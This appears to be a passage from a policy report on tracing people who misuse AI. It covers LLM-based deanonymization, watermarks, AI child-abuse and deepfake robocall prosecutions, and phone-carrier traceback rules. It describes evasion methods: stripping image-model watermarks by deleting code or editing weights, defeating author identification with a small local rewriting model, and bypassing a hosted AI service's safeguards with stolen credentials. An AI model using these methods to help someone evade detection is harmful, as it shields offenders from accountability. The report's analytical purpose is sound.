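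Lin stresses that offenders can't be sure of staying hidden either, because one careless login or a decoy computer set up to watch intruders may expose them. In phone fraud, investigators have another way to find the caller, since carriers can trace a suspect call back from one company to the next.

### Matching what people write

People differ in how often they write "since" rather than "because", and each such habit reveals a little about the writer. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, combines many of these habits into a profile. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tested it with up to 100,000 candidate authors in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*. The largest comparable tests before then had used about 300.

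*Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), a blog post, describes a test of whether a program could identify bloggers by their writing style. The researchers turned each blog post into about 1,200 numbers, such as the frequency of uppercase words, and left out words that would reveal the topic. They then treated three posts from one blog as anonymous and had the program rank all the blogs as possible sources. Its first guess was right 20% of the time. In 35% of cases, the right author was among its top twenty guesses, a list short enough for a detective to check by hand. When the program could decline to answer, over 80% of its answers were correct, but it identified only about 10% of authors.

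Police would usually face a harder problem, because someone's posts on a criminal forum differ in subject and mood from their ordinary writing. To imitate this, the researchers found about 2,000 pairs of blogs by the same author and tried to use one blog in each pair to find the other. The success rate fell to about 12%.

Large language models (LLMs) can identify people from what they write as well as how they write. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and usernames, summarised each person's posts, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to name 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

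In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000. A model summarised every account, and software converted the summaries into lists of numbers that were closer together for similar people. One model chose the best match from the nearest hundred, and a stronger one checked that choice and rated its confidence in it. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were correct, the system found 45.1% of the matching accounts. An older method, which compared attributes such as employer and city, found 0.1%.

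These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because people who advertise their LinkedIn page aren't hiding, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. In a more realistic test on interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted before publication, their agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists. The method also works better on people who write more. Among Reddit users who discussed films in two different communities, the system linked 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

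There is a further difficulty for the police, who don't know whether a suspect has any other account to find. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of answers that will be correct:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a system matches 45% of the suspects who have an account to the right one and 0.5% to the wrong one, and also names somebody for 1% of the suspects who have no account to find. These are round numbers chosen for illustration. If every suspect has an account, 99% of the system's answers are correct. If only one in a hundred does, 31% are correct (0.0045 ÷ 0.01445), and most of the people the system names are innocent. A stricter threshold makes more of the answers correct but finds fewer people. Lermen and colleagues calculate that when only one person in 10,000 has a match, their system could keep 90% of its answers correct and still find about 9% of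 those who do.

Offenders can also disguise their writing style easily. In 2012, rewriting by hand seemed to be enough to hide an author's identity, and a small model can now do the rewriting in seconds. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, had a local open-weight model rewrite old blog posts, work emails and news stories to sound clearer and more professional. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and, at 16 bits each, fit in 3 GB of memory. An author-recognition program picked the right one of 50 bloggers 81.5% of the time before the rewriting and 15% afterwards. For email, the figure fell from 71.3% to 18.8%. In a test with 20 bloggers, eight original messages were enough to identify everyone, but accuracy on rewritten messages levelled off at around half as more text was added.

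News stories were the exception. Accuracy fell only from 71% to 70%, because each journalist covered a particular subject and could be identified by it. Rewriting should therefore do much less against a system that identifies authors by content. If someone mentions their home town, trade and football club, those details remain after a model has tidied the grammar.

Using AI to disguise writing makes people sound alike, but that doesn't mean it can make one person's writing pass for another's. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that three AI models pushed personal stories towards a similar style. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) instructed GPT-4o to imitate particular people's emails, text messages and tweets, but the imitations did not pass as genuine in the tests that forensic linguists use. The experiment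 tested only written instructions, so a model trained on a victim's messages might produce better imitations.

Matching a suspect's writing style is weaker evidence in court than it used to be. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) advises experts to treat AI involvement as a competing explanation, and warns that performance drops on short, noisy or mixed texts. Scam messages often have all three problems, and a phone fraudster may be reading a script they did not write. Image makers who chat with one another under the same username for years are much easier to identify.

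### Following the payments

Bitcoin users pay under pseudonyms, but anyone can see every payment on the public ledger. *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) used that ledger to put names to a significant part of the Bitcoin economy.

Each Bitcoin address works like a numbered account with its own secret key, and a payment can draw on several addresses at once. If addresses A and B fund one payment, and B and C fund another, the same owner probably holds the keys to all three. This groups the addresses without naming the owner. To get names, researchers made 344 transactions with exchanges, online wallets, shops, gambling sites and other services, and noted which addresses these businesses used. Once they had linked one address to a business, they could link the rest of its group to that business too.

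An individual offender's group of Bitcoin addresses would usually still have no name attached. But offenders who want dollars or euros often swap their cryptocurrency at an exchange. Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded that an agency that could subpoena exchanges would be well placed to learn who was paying whom. They thought this made Bitcoin a poor choice for large-scale money laundering.

The method has known gaps. Strangers can combine their payments in one transaction, which breaks the assumption that a single owner controls all the addresses behind it. Monero, another cryptocurrency, hides senders and amounts by design. An exchange that never checked its customers' identities cannot provide a name.

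The best-known success predates the current generation of AI tools. Welcome to Video sold videos of child sexual abuse for bitcoin on the dark web, which people reach through tools such as Tor. In 2019 the U.S. Department of Justice reported in *South Korean National and Hundreds of Others Charged Worldwide* that tax investigators had traced payments on bitcoin's ledger to the site's administrator and its server in South Korea. Police seized the server, used its data to help find customers, and sent leads to 38 countries. They arrested 337 users and rescued at least 23 children whom users were abusing.

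The share of customers arrested is hard to estimate. The server held over a million bitcoin addresses, but the site created one for every new account, whether or not the person ever paid. The Next Web's *Hundreds charged after takedown of child exploitation site* (2019) reported 7,300 payments worth over $730,000. If the average customer paid twice, there were about 3,650 customers, and roughly one in eleven had been arrested by then. That is a high rate for an online crime, but it depended on the shop having a central server.

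### Marks that point to a model

Investigators might also start from the output, which may carry a watermark, a hidden pattern that software adds to text, images or sound so that a detector can recognise them later. In a text watermark that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words anew at each step, and the software makes the model more likely to choose green ones. Someone writing without the key uses green words about as often as chance would predict.

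Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-word message contains 140 green words. The average by chance would be 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1 words. The message is 5.7 standard deviations above that average, which would happen by accident less than once in ten million messages. Now suppose the sender rewords half of it. The untouched half still has 70 green words and the reworded half has about 50, so the total falls to 120, or 2.8 standard deviations above average. Roughly one ordinary message in 400 would score that high, which is too many false matches for a platform that checks millions of messages to act on.

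A local user can avoid the watermark without rewording anything, because the nudge that creates it happens in the program that runs the model, and local users choose their own program. The original release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, added its watermark after producing the picture, and users could turn it off by deleting a line of code. Developers can instead train the watermark into the weights, but Tse and colleagues warn that users can strip or bypass it through further training, editing the weights or changing the software that runs the model.

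A developer can also fingerprint a model, for example by training it to give a peculiar answer to a secret question, then putting that question to any service that seems to be running a copy. This can show that a derivative model came from a particular original, although Tse and colleagues say that such signals are harder to sustain once the weights are public. An investigator who has only a scam script or a picture can't use this test, because they have no model to question.

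*Two Birds with One Stone* (2025) describes software that guesses which model wrote a text from the writing alone, without a watermark. When the texts were altered, for example by translating them into French and back, accuracy on GPT-4's writing fell by 9.03%, the largest drop for any model tested. The software is therefore fairly robust to such changes, but it identifies only the model, not the person who used it.

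Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same file, so for a popular model, even a watermark that nobody could remove would leave millions of suspects. A model host could give each customer a slightly different copy so that the watermark could be traced to an account. But the host would need to know who its customers were, and if a customer passed on their copy, the watermark would identify that customer instead of the person who misused the model.

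Marks in AI-generated images are still useful when they don't identify anyone. Social networks can use them to spot synthetic pictures, and police can use them to learn that the child in an abuse image may not exist, which saves them from searching for a victim.

### How AI offenders were found

In May 2024, US prosecutors announced charges against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, for making, distributing and possessing obscene images of children. They alleged that he had made thousands of images with Stable Diffusion and sent some to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram. Instagram reported the account to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passed the tip to the police. Investigators then found images on his laptop and evidence of the prompts used to make them. This is consistent with him running the model locally. The case began with the images sent on Instagram, and no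 AI company had any part in finding him.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the possession charge, reasoning that the US Constitution protects the private possession of obscene material at home when it involves no real child. The government appealed the dismissal, and the other charges went ahead. If the judge's reasoning holds, someone who makes wholly synthetic images in private and doesn't share them might not face a federal possession charge, even if police identify them.

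Danish police led a broader case, Operation Cumberland, which Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced the same month. Their main suspect, a Danish man they arrested in November 2024, ran a website where he shared AI-generated images of child abuse with users who paid a small fee for a password. By the end of February, police forces from 19 countries had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. Europol did not name the image generator, so it is unclear whether he ran it locally. Either way, his customers had paid for access to a website whose operator police could arrest.

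In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia over misuse of its hosted Azure OpenAI service, not a local model. It accused them of using stolen customer credentials to reach the service, bypassing its safeguards, and reselling access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft had its own records to work from, and the court let it seize a website the group relied on. Members then began to speculate in chat channels about who would be named, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers blaming one another. In February 2025 Microsoft added the names of four people in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam to the complaint.

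The Wisconsin and Danish investigations began with the suspects' dealings with other people. Most of the large numbers, including the arrests that xAI reported, also depend on hosted records. These are all successes, so they can't show how many local users went unnoticed. Someone who never sends, sells or boasts about an image avoids everything that exposed Anderegg and the Danish site's customers.

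### Suing someone without a name

Microsoft used what American lawyers call a John Doe suit. It lets a victim go to court before knowing whom to blame, and usually works like this:

1. The victim files a complaint against "John Doe" and describes what Doe did.
2. The victim asks the judge for permission to gather evidence early, since there is no known defendant to exchange evidence with.
3. The victim subpoenas a company that dealt with Doe. A social network may supply an email address and a network address, and a second subpoena to the internet provider may turn the network address into a subscriber's name.
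4. The victim amends the complaint to replace "John Doe" with the real name, and has the papers delivered to that person.

Someone whose face appears in a sexual image could start with the platform that carried it.

Each step can fail for the reasons Lin gives, and for legal ones. Many American courts require evidence of wrongdoing before they unmask an anonymous speaker. A subscriber's name may also not be enough to identify the person responsible. In 2018 a federal appeals court dismissed a film company's copyright claim against the owner of an adult care home, because paying for an internet connection that residents and visitors could use did not make the owner the infringer. The deadline for suing can also pass while subpoenas are outstanding, and some courts won't let a plaintiff add the defendant's real name after that.

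Most families of teenagers shown in fake nude pictures can't pay investigators and lawyers for months, as Microsoft can. Foreign defendants with no US assets can ignore a US judgment. A Doe suit can still help, because a court may order a company to disable a site or an account while the defendants remain unknown. Public naming may also disrupt a group without any arrest. Rid and Buchanan note that offenders may abandon an operation or change their methods when they learn that someone has attributed it to them.

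### What identification does to deterrence

The usual way to estimate deterrence is to multiply the chance of punishment by the penalty and compare the result with the gain. Suppose a fraudster expects to make $20,000 in a year and would regard a conviction, with prison and repayment, as a $200,000 loss. Suppose also that courts convict 40% of the offenders whom the police identify. These figures are all assumptions.

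- If the police identify 5% of offenders, the chance of conviction is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%, and the expected penalty is $4,000.
- If they identify 50%, the chance of conviction is 20%, and the expected penalty is $40,000.

Fraud pays in the 5% case and loses money in the 50% case. The two sides balance when police identify 25% of offenders.

In theory, a government could reach the same balance at the 5% rate by making the penalty five times as severe, but the evidence suggests that this would work much less well. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much stronger evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime than that longer sentences do. In one study he discusses, the economists David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending in Florida barely fell when young people turned 18, even though courts begin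 to treat them as adults at that age and expected sentences jump.

Most of this research concerns street crime, where visible police officers make the risk of being caught obvious. An offender running a model at home sees no officers, and one who has never heard of anyone being caught may believe there is no risk. Because people respond to the risk they believe they face, publicity for cases such as Anderegg's may deter more people than longer sentences would.

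Better identification methods also do little if nobody uses them. In the 50% case, if police investigate only one offender in five, the chance of conviction falls to 4% and the expected penalty to $8,000, so fraud is profitable again. Rid and Buchanan's remark about damage applies here, since many small thefts attract less effort than one large one. The 40% conviction rate is also generous for fraudsters abroad, because police may identify them but be unable to arrest them.

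When the offender is a classmate, a school can punish them without extradition or a trial. Even a modest penalty might deter if schools and police took the complaints seriously. Overseas fraud comes closer to meeting Kraakman's test for putting duties on phone carriers and banks.

### The objection to identifying everyone

Techniques that identify anonymous offenders also work on people who have done nothing wrong. Lermen and colleagues warn of their use by governments looking for dissidents and journalists, companies linking forum posts to customer records, and stalkers. Narayanan and colleagues gave a similar warning about whistleblowers in 2012. Their blog post noted that American courts had generally upheld a right to anonymity when someone tried to make a service provider reveal a name. Style matching bypasses the courts because it needs only text that is already public.

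Supporters of police use can draw on Lin to reply that tools for hiding identity protect people who break into computers as well as people who say politically unpopular things. If nobody can tell who did something, nobody can punish it, and deterring the next offender becomes difficult. Supporters can add that an investigation starts with a crime and a particular account, and that judges can require a warrant. On this view, the threat to privacy comes from searching everybody without a reason, which the law can forbid.

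The reply is convincing for subpoenas and most payment tracing, but weaker for matching by content, because even a search for one suspect needs a large collection of other people's profiles to compare against. The burden also falls more heavily on lawful users, because an offender can disguise every message with a 3 GB model, while most lawful users don't know they might need to.

Limits on police use of the method wouldn't restore anonymity, since it costs a few dollars and uses tools that anyone can buy. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block it, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Limits on the police would still reduce the harm from mistakes. If a force used the method to name 1,000 people at 90% precision, about 100 of the names would be wrong, so a match could justify further inquiries but not an arrest.

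## Robocalls: making phone companies answer for their callers

The United States has already imposed duties on phone carriers on a large scale. A robocall is dialed by a machine and plays a recorded or artificial voice. Many are lawful, such as a school's closure notice, but fraudsters use them too, usually behind a false number. In December 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, used it to make carriers vouch for their callers and help find those calling illegally. The seven years since then are a test of Kraakman's theory against offenders who adapt. They also bear directly on fraudsters who use cloned voices, because they need a carrier for every call.

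### One call, three carriers

Suppose a fraudster abroad phones a pensioner in Ohio and makes a local bank's number show on the screen, a trick known as spoofing. The fraudster buys service from a small internet phone company in Texas. That company has no lines to Ohio, so it passes the call to a wholesale carrier, which passes it to the pensioner's mobile carrier.

The Texas company has to sign the call under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), which proposes new rules and explains the current ones, the company attaches a digital token containing its own name, the caller's number and one of three grades. With this grade, called an attestation, the company states how well it knows the caller and the caller's right to the number.

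- A means that the carrier knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number.
- B means that it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed the right to the number.
- C means that it can vouch for neither, as often happens with calls arriving from other networks.

The Texas company has a record of its customer, but the number belongs to a bank, so the highest grade it can honestly give is B. The token travels with the call to the mobile carrier, which checks the token's signature with a published key. The carrier then feeds the grade into software that connects the call, labels it as likely spam, or blocks it.

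The system examines only routing data, so it can't show whether a call is a scam or whether a machine is speaking, as the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains. The token also travels only through internet-based phone equipment. If the wholesale carrier still uses older switches, the token is lost and the mobile carrier receives an unsigned call.

A signature is useful only if outsiders can't forge it, so each carrier needs a certificate. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), a board drawn from the phone industry, sets the conditions for getting one. A contractor called iconectiv checks that carriers meet them, and one of 11 approved companies then issues the certificate. Certificates expire, so carriers have to show again that they qualify. STI-GA (2026) counted more than 1,900 participating carriers in 2025. More than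 550 joined that year, mostly after the FCC stopped carriers from signing with somebody else's certificate.

Carriers have duties besides signing. The Texas company must take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep its customers from placing illegal calls, which includes knowing who they are. The wholesale carrier must take reasonable steps to ensure the Texas company isn't sending it illegal calls in bulk. Both must also file a plan against illegal calls in the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public list the FCC opened in 2021. A carrier may accept calls directly only from companies on that list, so the FCC can cut off the Texas company by removing its entry.

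### Tracing the call back

If the pensioner reports the call, the number on the screen leads to the innocent bank. The Industry Traceback Group, a body of phone companies that the FCC appointed to trace such calls, instead asks the pensioner's mobile carrier which company passed it the call. The mobile carrier checks its records and names the wholesale carrier, which names the Texas company, which looks up its customer. Unlike a John Doe suit, this process doesn't require a judge.

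Investigators tracing a robocall once needed a separate subpoena for each carrier in the chain, according to the FCC's annual report to Congress, *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025). Since January 2024, each carrier has had 24 hours to answer a traceback request. The average traceback in 2024 had 4.9 steps, so it would take about five days if every carrier used the full 24 hours. Joshua Bercu, who runs the traceback group, told Congress that work which once took months now takes hours or days (*Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*, 2025).

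The Industry Traceback Group traces sample calls, each representing a whole campaign. It made 5,014 tracebacks in 2024, of which 1,408 involved live callers rather than recordings. Some ended without an answer. The group's *Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts of Suspected Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) lists 77 carriers that ignored at least three requests in 2024 and describes a growing number that said they couldn't find the call in their records.

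Automation would remove some of these delays. *Jäger* (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which carriers would store encrypted records of the calls they handle. An authorised investigator who already knew the details of one call could trace it in seconds, but could not browse other call records. The design works even if only some carriers join, although offenders would still look for carriers that hadn't.

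A successful traceback can lead to enforcement without anyone learning the caller's real name. The first carrier can warn its customer or cut the customer off. The group can also refer the case to the FCC or another agency. If a carrier ignores the FCC's warnings, the FCC can order the next carriers in the chain to refuse all its calls.

### The cloned-Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, residents began receiving calls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Fortune (2024) reported that their phones showed the personal number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. The calls reached roughly 20,000 people, according to *NH attorney general, FCC trace AI robocalls impersonating Biden back to Texas* (Rogers, 2024).

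Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the calls. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, although both Kramer and the Phillips campaign denied that the campaign knew of the plan. Paul Carpenter made the recording for $150 using ElevenLabs, a hosted voice service. The rest of the story would have been the same if he had used a local model.

Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting Corporation, which used the equipment of another company, Life Corporation. According to the FCC (2024), Life then used Lingo Telecom to put the calls on the public phone network. Lingo signed the calls at level A, even though the number was Sullivan's and Lingo's customer had no right to it. This falsely assured carriers further along that the caller was entitled to the number.

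New Hampshire's attorney general announced an investigation on 22 January. After investigators identified particular calls, the Industry Traceback Group traced them to Life Corporation and its owner, Walter Monk. The attorney general named the source on 6 February, 16 days after the calls, in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). The state ordered Life Corporation to stop, and on the same day the FCC warned Lingo that it could lose its connection to other carriers.

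The traceback led to companies, and further evidence connected them to Kramer. Carpenter told NBC News that Kramer had placed the order, and he gave the network screenshots of text messages and payments. Kramer confirmed the account but said he had wanted to provoke stricter rules on deepfakes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden robocall scam mastermind fined $6 million for New Hampshire plot*.

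In May 2024, New Hampshire prosecutors obtained an indictment of Kramer for felony voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, a lesser offence. The FCC proposed fines of $6 million for Kramer, over the false caller ID, and $2 million for Lingo, over the way it had signed the calls. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) explains that the cases did not rest on the law restricting calls with an "artificial" voice, which the FCC had ruled in February covers voices made by AI.

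Lingo settled in August 2024, seven months after the calls, agreeing to pay $1 million and check its customers' information more thoroughly. In September the FCC imposed the full $6 million fine on Kramer, with one commissioner dissenting, and in December it referred the unpaid fine to the Justice Department. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of every charge. The defence had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden, whose name wasn't on the ballot, wasn't a candidate.

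The FCC got a settlement from the carrier much sooner than anyone got a penalty from Kramer, who ordered the calls. He was easier to pursue than most fraudsters because he lived in the United States, hired American companies and admitted what he had done. If enforcement against such a person can fail, the case for duties on carriers is strong. Those duties didn't prevent the calls, though they helped investigators afterwards.

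### Evidence that the duties reduce illegal calls

Supporters often cite an illegal robocall campaign about car warranties, which placed more than 5 billion calls in three months of 2021. In *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy*, Rupy (2026) told Congress that the calls fell by 80% within 24 hours when the FCC told American carriers to act against the campaign. Rupy is a telecommunications lawyer who helped to develop the traceback group and advises clients on fighting illegal calls. He took the figure from an FCC order against the campaign's operators, so the agency was reporting the success of its own action. The fall is believable because a single network of companies was behind an enormous number of similar calls, but it is weak evidence about smaller campaigns or what the callers did next.

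Rupy also cites the traceback group's claim that 95% of completed tracebacks in 2022 resulted in action, but "action" is a broad term. The first carrier warned the caller or cut the caller off in nearly 70% of completed tracebacks. That share was 84% in 2023 and 69% in 2024. None of these percentages include traces that reached a dead end, and callers who are only warned keep their phone service. USTelecom, a trade association for phone companies, runs the group, and its members would face heavier regulation if Congress thought tracebacks weren't working.

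The longer trends are encouraging but mixed. Bercu, who is also a USTelecom executive, testified that robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had fallen by more than 70% from just under 4 million a year before the TRACED Act. Scam robocalls were about 50% below their March 2021 peak, according to YouMail, a company that sells call blocking. The FCC's complaint figures, which count some complaints more than once, show a smaller improvement. Complaints about false caller ID fell by 46%, from 53,763 in 2020 to 29,180 in 2024. Complaints about unwanted sales calls fell by 21% over the same period, but rose by 26% in 2024. People may also complain less because they have stopped answering unknown numbers.

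*Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024), an academic study, compared consumer complaints, enforcement records and about 3 million calls to honeypots, which are phone lines that researchers or companies keep to attract unwanted calls. The results from these sources were largely consistent. Unsolicited calls were slowly declining, although volumes remained high, and robocallers had adapted to STIR/SHAKEN. Some of the data came from industry, but the researchers had no stake in defending a phone service.

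The total number of robocalls has not collapsed. Americans received 4.2 billion in April 2026, including lawful calls, or about 13 each, according to YouMail data cited by the Congressional Research Service. *Robocalls Aren't Going Away* (Linask, 2025) reports that the analytics company TNS counted 18.9 billion in the first four months of 2025, nearly 12% more than a year earlier. YouMail and TNS count differently, so their figures don't show whether calls fell between those dates. The Congressional Research Service observes that volume often drops after a crackdown and then recovers as callers find a way around it.

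Meanwhile, fraud losses have risen. Bercu put the 2024 increase at 25% to 30%, depending on which agency is counting, and attributed it to targeted scams, some of which begin outside the phone network. For 2025, Americans reported more than $3.5 billion in losses to impostors, who used automated text messages more than any other method of contact. Fraud can therefore rise even while scam robocalls fall sharply, but we can't judge from these totals whether call signing works, because STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover texts.

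Fines contribute little to enforcement. The FCC has to ask the Justice Department to sue to collect them, and the department actively pursued two of the nine cases the FCC sent it between January 2018 and November 2023. The FCC reported that neither agency collected any penalties for illegal robocalls in 2024, but the Congressional Research Service says the Justice Department recovered $9.9 million that year from an Idaho resident who had placed thousands of spoofed calls. That year, a company also accepted a $10 million penalty that it couldn't pay. Bercu told Congress that most of the people found through tracebacks are criminals whom fines don't deter.

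### Missing and misleading signatures

Nearly half of all calls still arrive without a signature. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) puts the signed share at 54.3%, then the highest in more than five years of monthly counts, and the share rose to 54.8% in August. The data come from TransNexus' own customers, and the company sells signing software, so it gains when carriers worry about unsigned calls. But its counting method has changed little since 2021, so the slow rise is credible.

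Small carriers account for much of the gap. TNS (2026) found that 85% of calls between the seven largest carriers carried signatures in 2025, compared with 17.5% of calls between smaller ones. Many smaller carriers still use older equipment that can't transmit the token. TNS had just launched a service for replacing that equipment, so it also had a commercial interest in the finding. Still, fraudsters would have reason to prefer small carriers, because a call that enters through one is much less likely to carry evidence of where it came from.

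A signature can also be wrong, as Lingo's was. In July 2026, 1.7% of calls signed at level A were robocalls, compared with 5.2% at level B and 8.7% at level C. The grade therefore tells the receiving carrier something. But far more calls carry an A than a B or C, so many robocalls still get the top grade. The calculation for 1,000 calls arriving in July looks like this:

- 337 had an A, and 1.7% of them, or about 5.7, were robocalls.
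- 62 had a B, and 5.2% of them, or about 3.2, were robocalls.
- 81 had a C, and 8.7% of them, or about 7.0, were robocalls.

About 36% of these graded robocalls had an A (5.7 ÷ 15.9). A carrier that blocked every call with a C would stop fewer than half of the graded robocalls, and 91% of the calls it blocked would not be robocalls.

TransNexus ranks carriers by the share of their signed calls that are robocalls, and in July the ten with the highest shares gave an A, the best grade, to 98.6% of the calls they signed. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (TransNexus, 2026) puts the August figure at 71%. The figure evidently varies from month to month, but even 71% shows how little the grade means when the carrier assigning it profits from the calls.

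The phone industry has moved slowly against dishonest signers. In August 2025 the FCC removed 185 and then more than 1,200 carriers from the Robocall Mitigation Database. STI-GA reported that by the end of the year, only seven carriers had lost the right to sign calls because they were removed from the database. Many of the others had never had that right, and some quickly filed again or had a second entry under another name. That year, 99 carriers lost signing rights for not paying their fees and another 99 for not supplying the data used to calculate them.

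### Where the callers went

Kraakman warned that wrongdoers would look for a dishonest gatekeeper, and some of the phone system's gatekeepers are themselves fraudsters. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a summary of what the traceback group presented to the FCC, describes 30 or more new carriers appearing in tracebacks each month. Some carriers had entered the database under stolen identities. Bercu described networks of shell companies that sign up with a legitimate carrier, send illegal calls until somebody notices, and return under a new name. Starting again is easy because an internet phone company can run on rented servers with hardly any staff.

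The calls are also cheap. Wholesale rates to American mobile phones are below a cent a minute, and some carriers bill in six-second units. With those carriers, a million six-second calls cost less than $1,000, so losing an account costs a fraudster very little.

At any one time, though, illegal calls are concentrated among a few carriers. David Frankel, who runs the conferencing company ZipDX and has long campaigned against robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers handled 80% of the illegal calls in ZipDX's data and that 45 handled 90%. The database has about 11,000 entries, so those few carriers look like a promising target. But with 30 new names a month, the FCC would have to keep finding new offenders after removing the old ones. Some of the new names belong to honest carriers, since tracebacks also identify companies that passed a bad call along.

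Carriers in the middle of the chain could help, but they have the weak incentive Kraakman described because they earn money from the calls they carry. Consumer advocates told the FCC that other carriers kept accepting scam calls from a company called SK Teleco after repeated tracebacks had shown them where the calls came from.

Other callers disguise themselves as ordinary customers. A SIM box holds many mobile SIM cards and turns internet calls into mobile ones. To the carrier, the calls appear to come from thousands of separate subscribers on its own trusted network, so it may sign them at level A. Fraudsters also break into the internal phone systems of real businesses and call from there. Carriers claimed that a customer's system or account had been hacked in about 7% of the tracebacks completed in 2024. Some callers use thousands of real numbers once or twice each, so that no single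 number attracts attention.

The share of the traceback group's tracebacks that ended abroad fell from about half in 2020 to under 10% in 2025. This is one of the group's more hopeful findings, but it is hard to interpret because the count relies on carriers' own reports of where they are located, and foreign operations can use shell companies and SIM boxes to look American. The Congressional Research Service still cites research suggesting that much illegal calling, and perhaps most, starts overseas.

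Fraudsters who moved to SIM boxes are still worse off, because the boxes are more expensive than internet calling and somebody usually has to be in the United States to run them. Bercu called that person "someone we can more easily put in handcuffs". Pressure on carriers can therefore give police a suspect within reach even when the fraudster is overseas. USTelecom reports that a task force of its traceback group and the big mobile carriers has reduced illegal calls from SIM boxes, although this is its own account of its work.

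### The FCC's proposals of 2026

The FCC made three proposals to tighten the system in 2026. In April it asked for comments on what information carriers should collect from new and renewing customers, and how they should verify and keep it. The current rule requires carriers to know their customers but lets each carrier decide how.

In May, the FCC proposed that before accepting calls from another company, a carrier would have to collect its legal name, a physical address that isn't a mailbox or virtual office, the identities of its leaders, and the names of everyone who owns at least 10% of it. The carrier would also have to verify this information, check the company's compliance record, monitor its traffic, and refuse service if it was a likely source of illegal calls. The current duty concerns a "high volume of illegal traffic", while the new one would cover every illegal call. The FCC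 also proposed stricter conditions for each attestation level and a ban on accepting unsigned calls over internet-based equipment.

The FCC gave practical reasons for demanding more of carriers than of ordinary customers. The country had 471 million phone connections in 2024 but only about 11,000 carriers in the database, and a carrier that wants its calls to go through has a strong incentive to answer questions. This seems right, because checking every household thoroughly would burden millions of people who have never placed an illegal call, while a rule for carriers applies to businesses that are already asking to join a regulated network.

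In the third proposal, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (July 2026), the FCC asks how to keep dishonest carriers out of the database, find and remove those already in it, and prevent them from returning. This proposal deals most directly with shell companies. A bill in Congress, the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, would require carriers to post a bond before doing business. If a shell company lost its bond each time it was caught, coming back under a new name would be much more expensive.

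Parts of the industry object. Rupy told Congress that fixed requirements would burden honest companies while fraudsters changed their methods. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association for competing phone companies, opposed a separate FCC plan to limit the resale of phone numbers and urged the agency to finish the move to internet-based equipment first. Its members would bear the cost of the limits, but its alternative addresses a real weakness, because no rule about grades can help when a call's token is lost on the way. The FCC itself warned that collecting sensitive personal and business data could create new risks without safeguards.

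None of this will change much soon, because the May proposal would give carriers at least a year after the final rules are published before the new checks take effect, and another six months to review the companies they already serve.

### What carries over to local models

The phone rules are enforceable because every call to an American number ends with a regulated carrier. That carrier may refuse calls from companies that aren't on the list, so even a foreign fraudster needs a listed company somewhere along the route. A prompt to a locally run model passes through no other company, so no third party can sign it, refuse it or record it for a later traceback. A government could order developers to adopt something like STIR/SHAKEN for open-weight models, but the user would control both ends of the connection.

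The rules apply to a fraudster once the model's voice goes out over a phone line. They are the same whether the voice comes from a local model, a hosted one or a human being, so the carrier needs to know who its customer is and whether that customer may use the number, but not whether the voice is AI-generated. In the New Hampshire case, investigators traced the calls without first having to identify the program that made the voice.

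AI may still weaken the other half of the system, which looks for suspicious patterns. The old recorded scams were easy to notice because they involved millions of identical short calls. Bercu described voice tools that pause, laugh and apologise like a person. With such tools, one fraudster could hold many conversations, each adapted to the victim, without hiring a call centre. If the calls also came from different numbers, they would look more like ordinary traffic. The shift towards fewer, more convincing calls had already begun. The traceback group more than doubled its traces of targeted live scams between 2023 and 2024, though partly because it had chosen to look for them.

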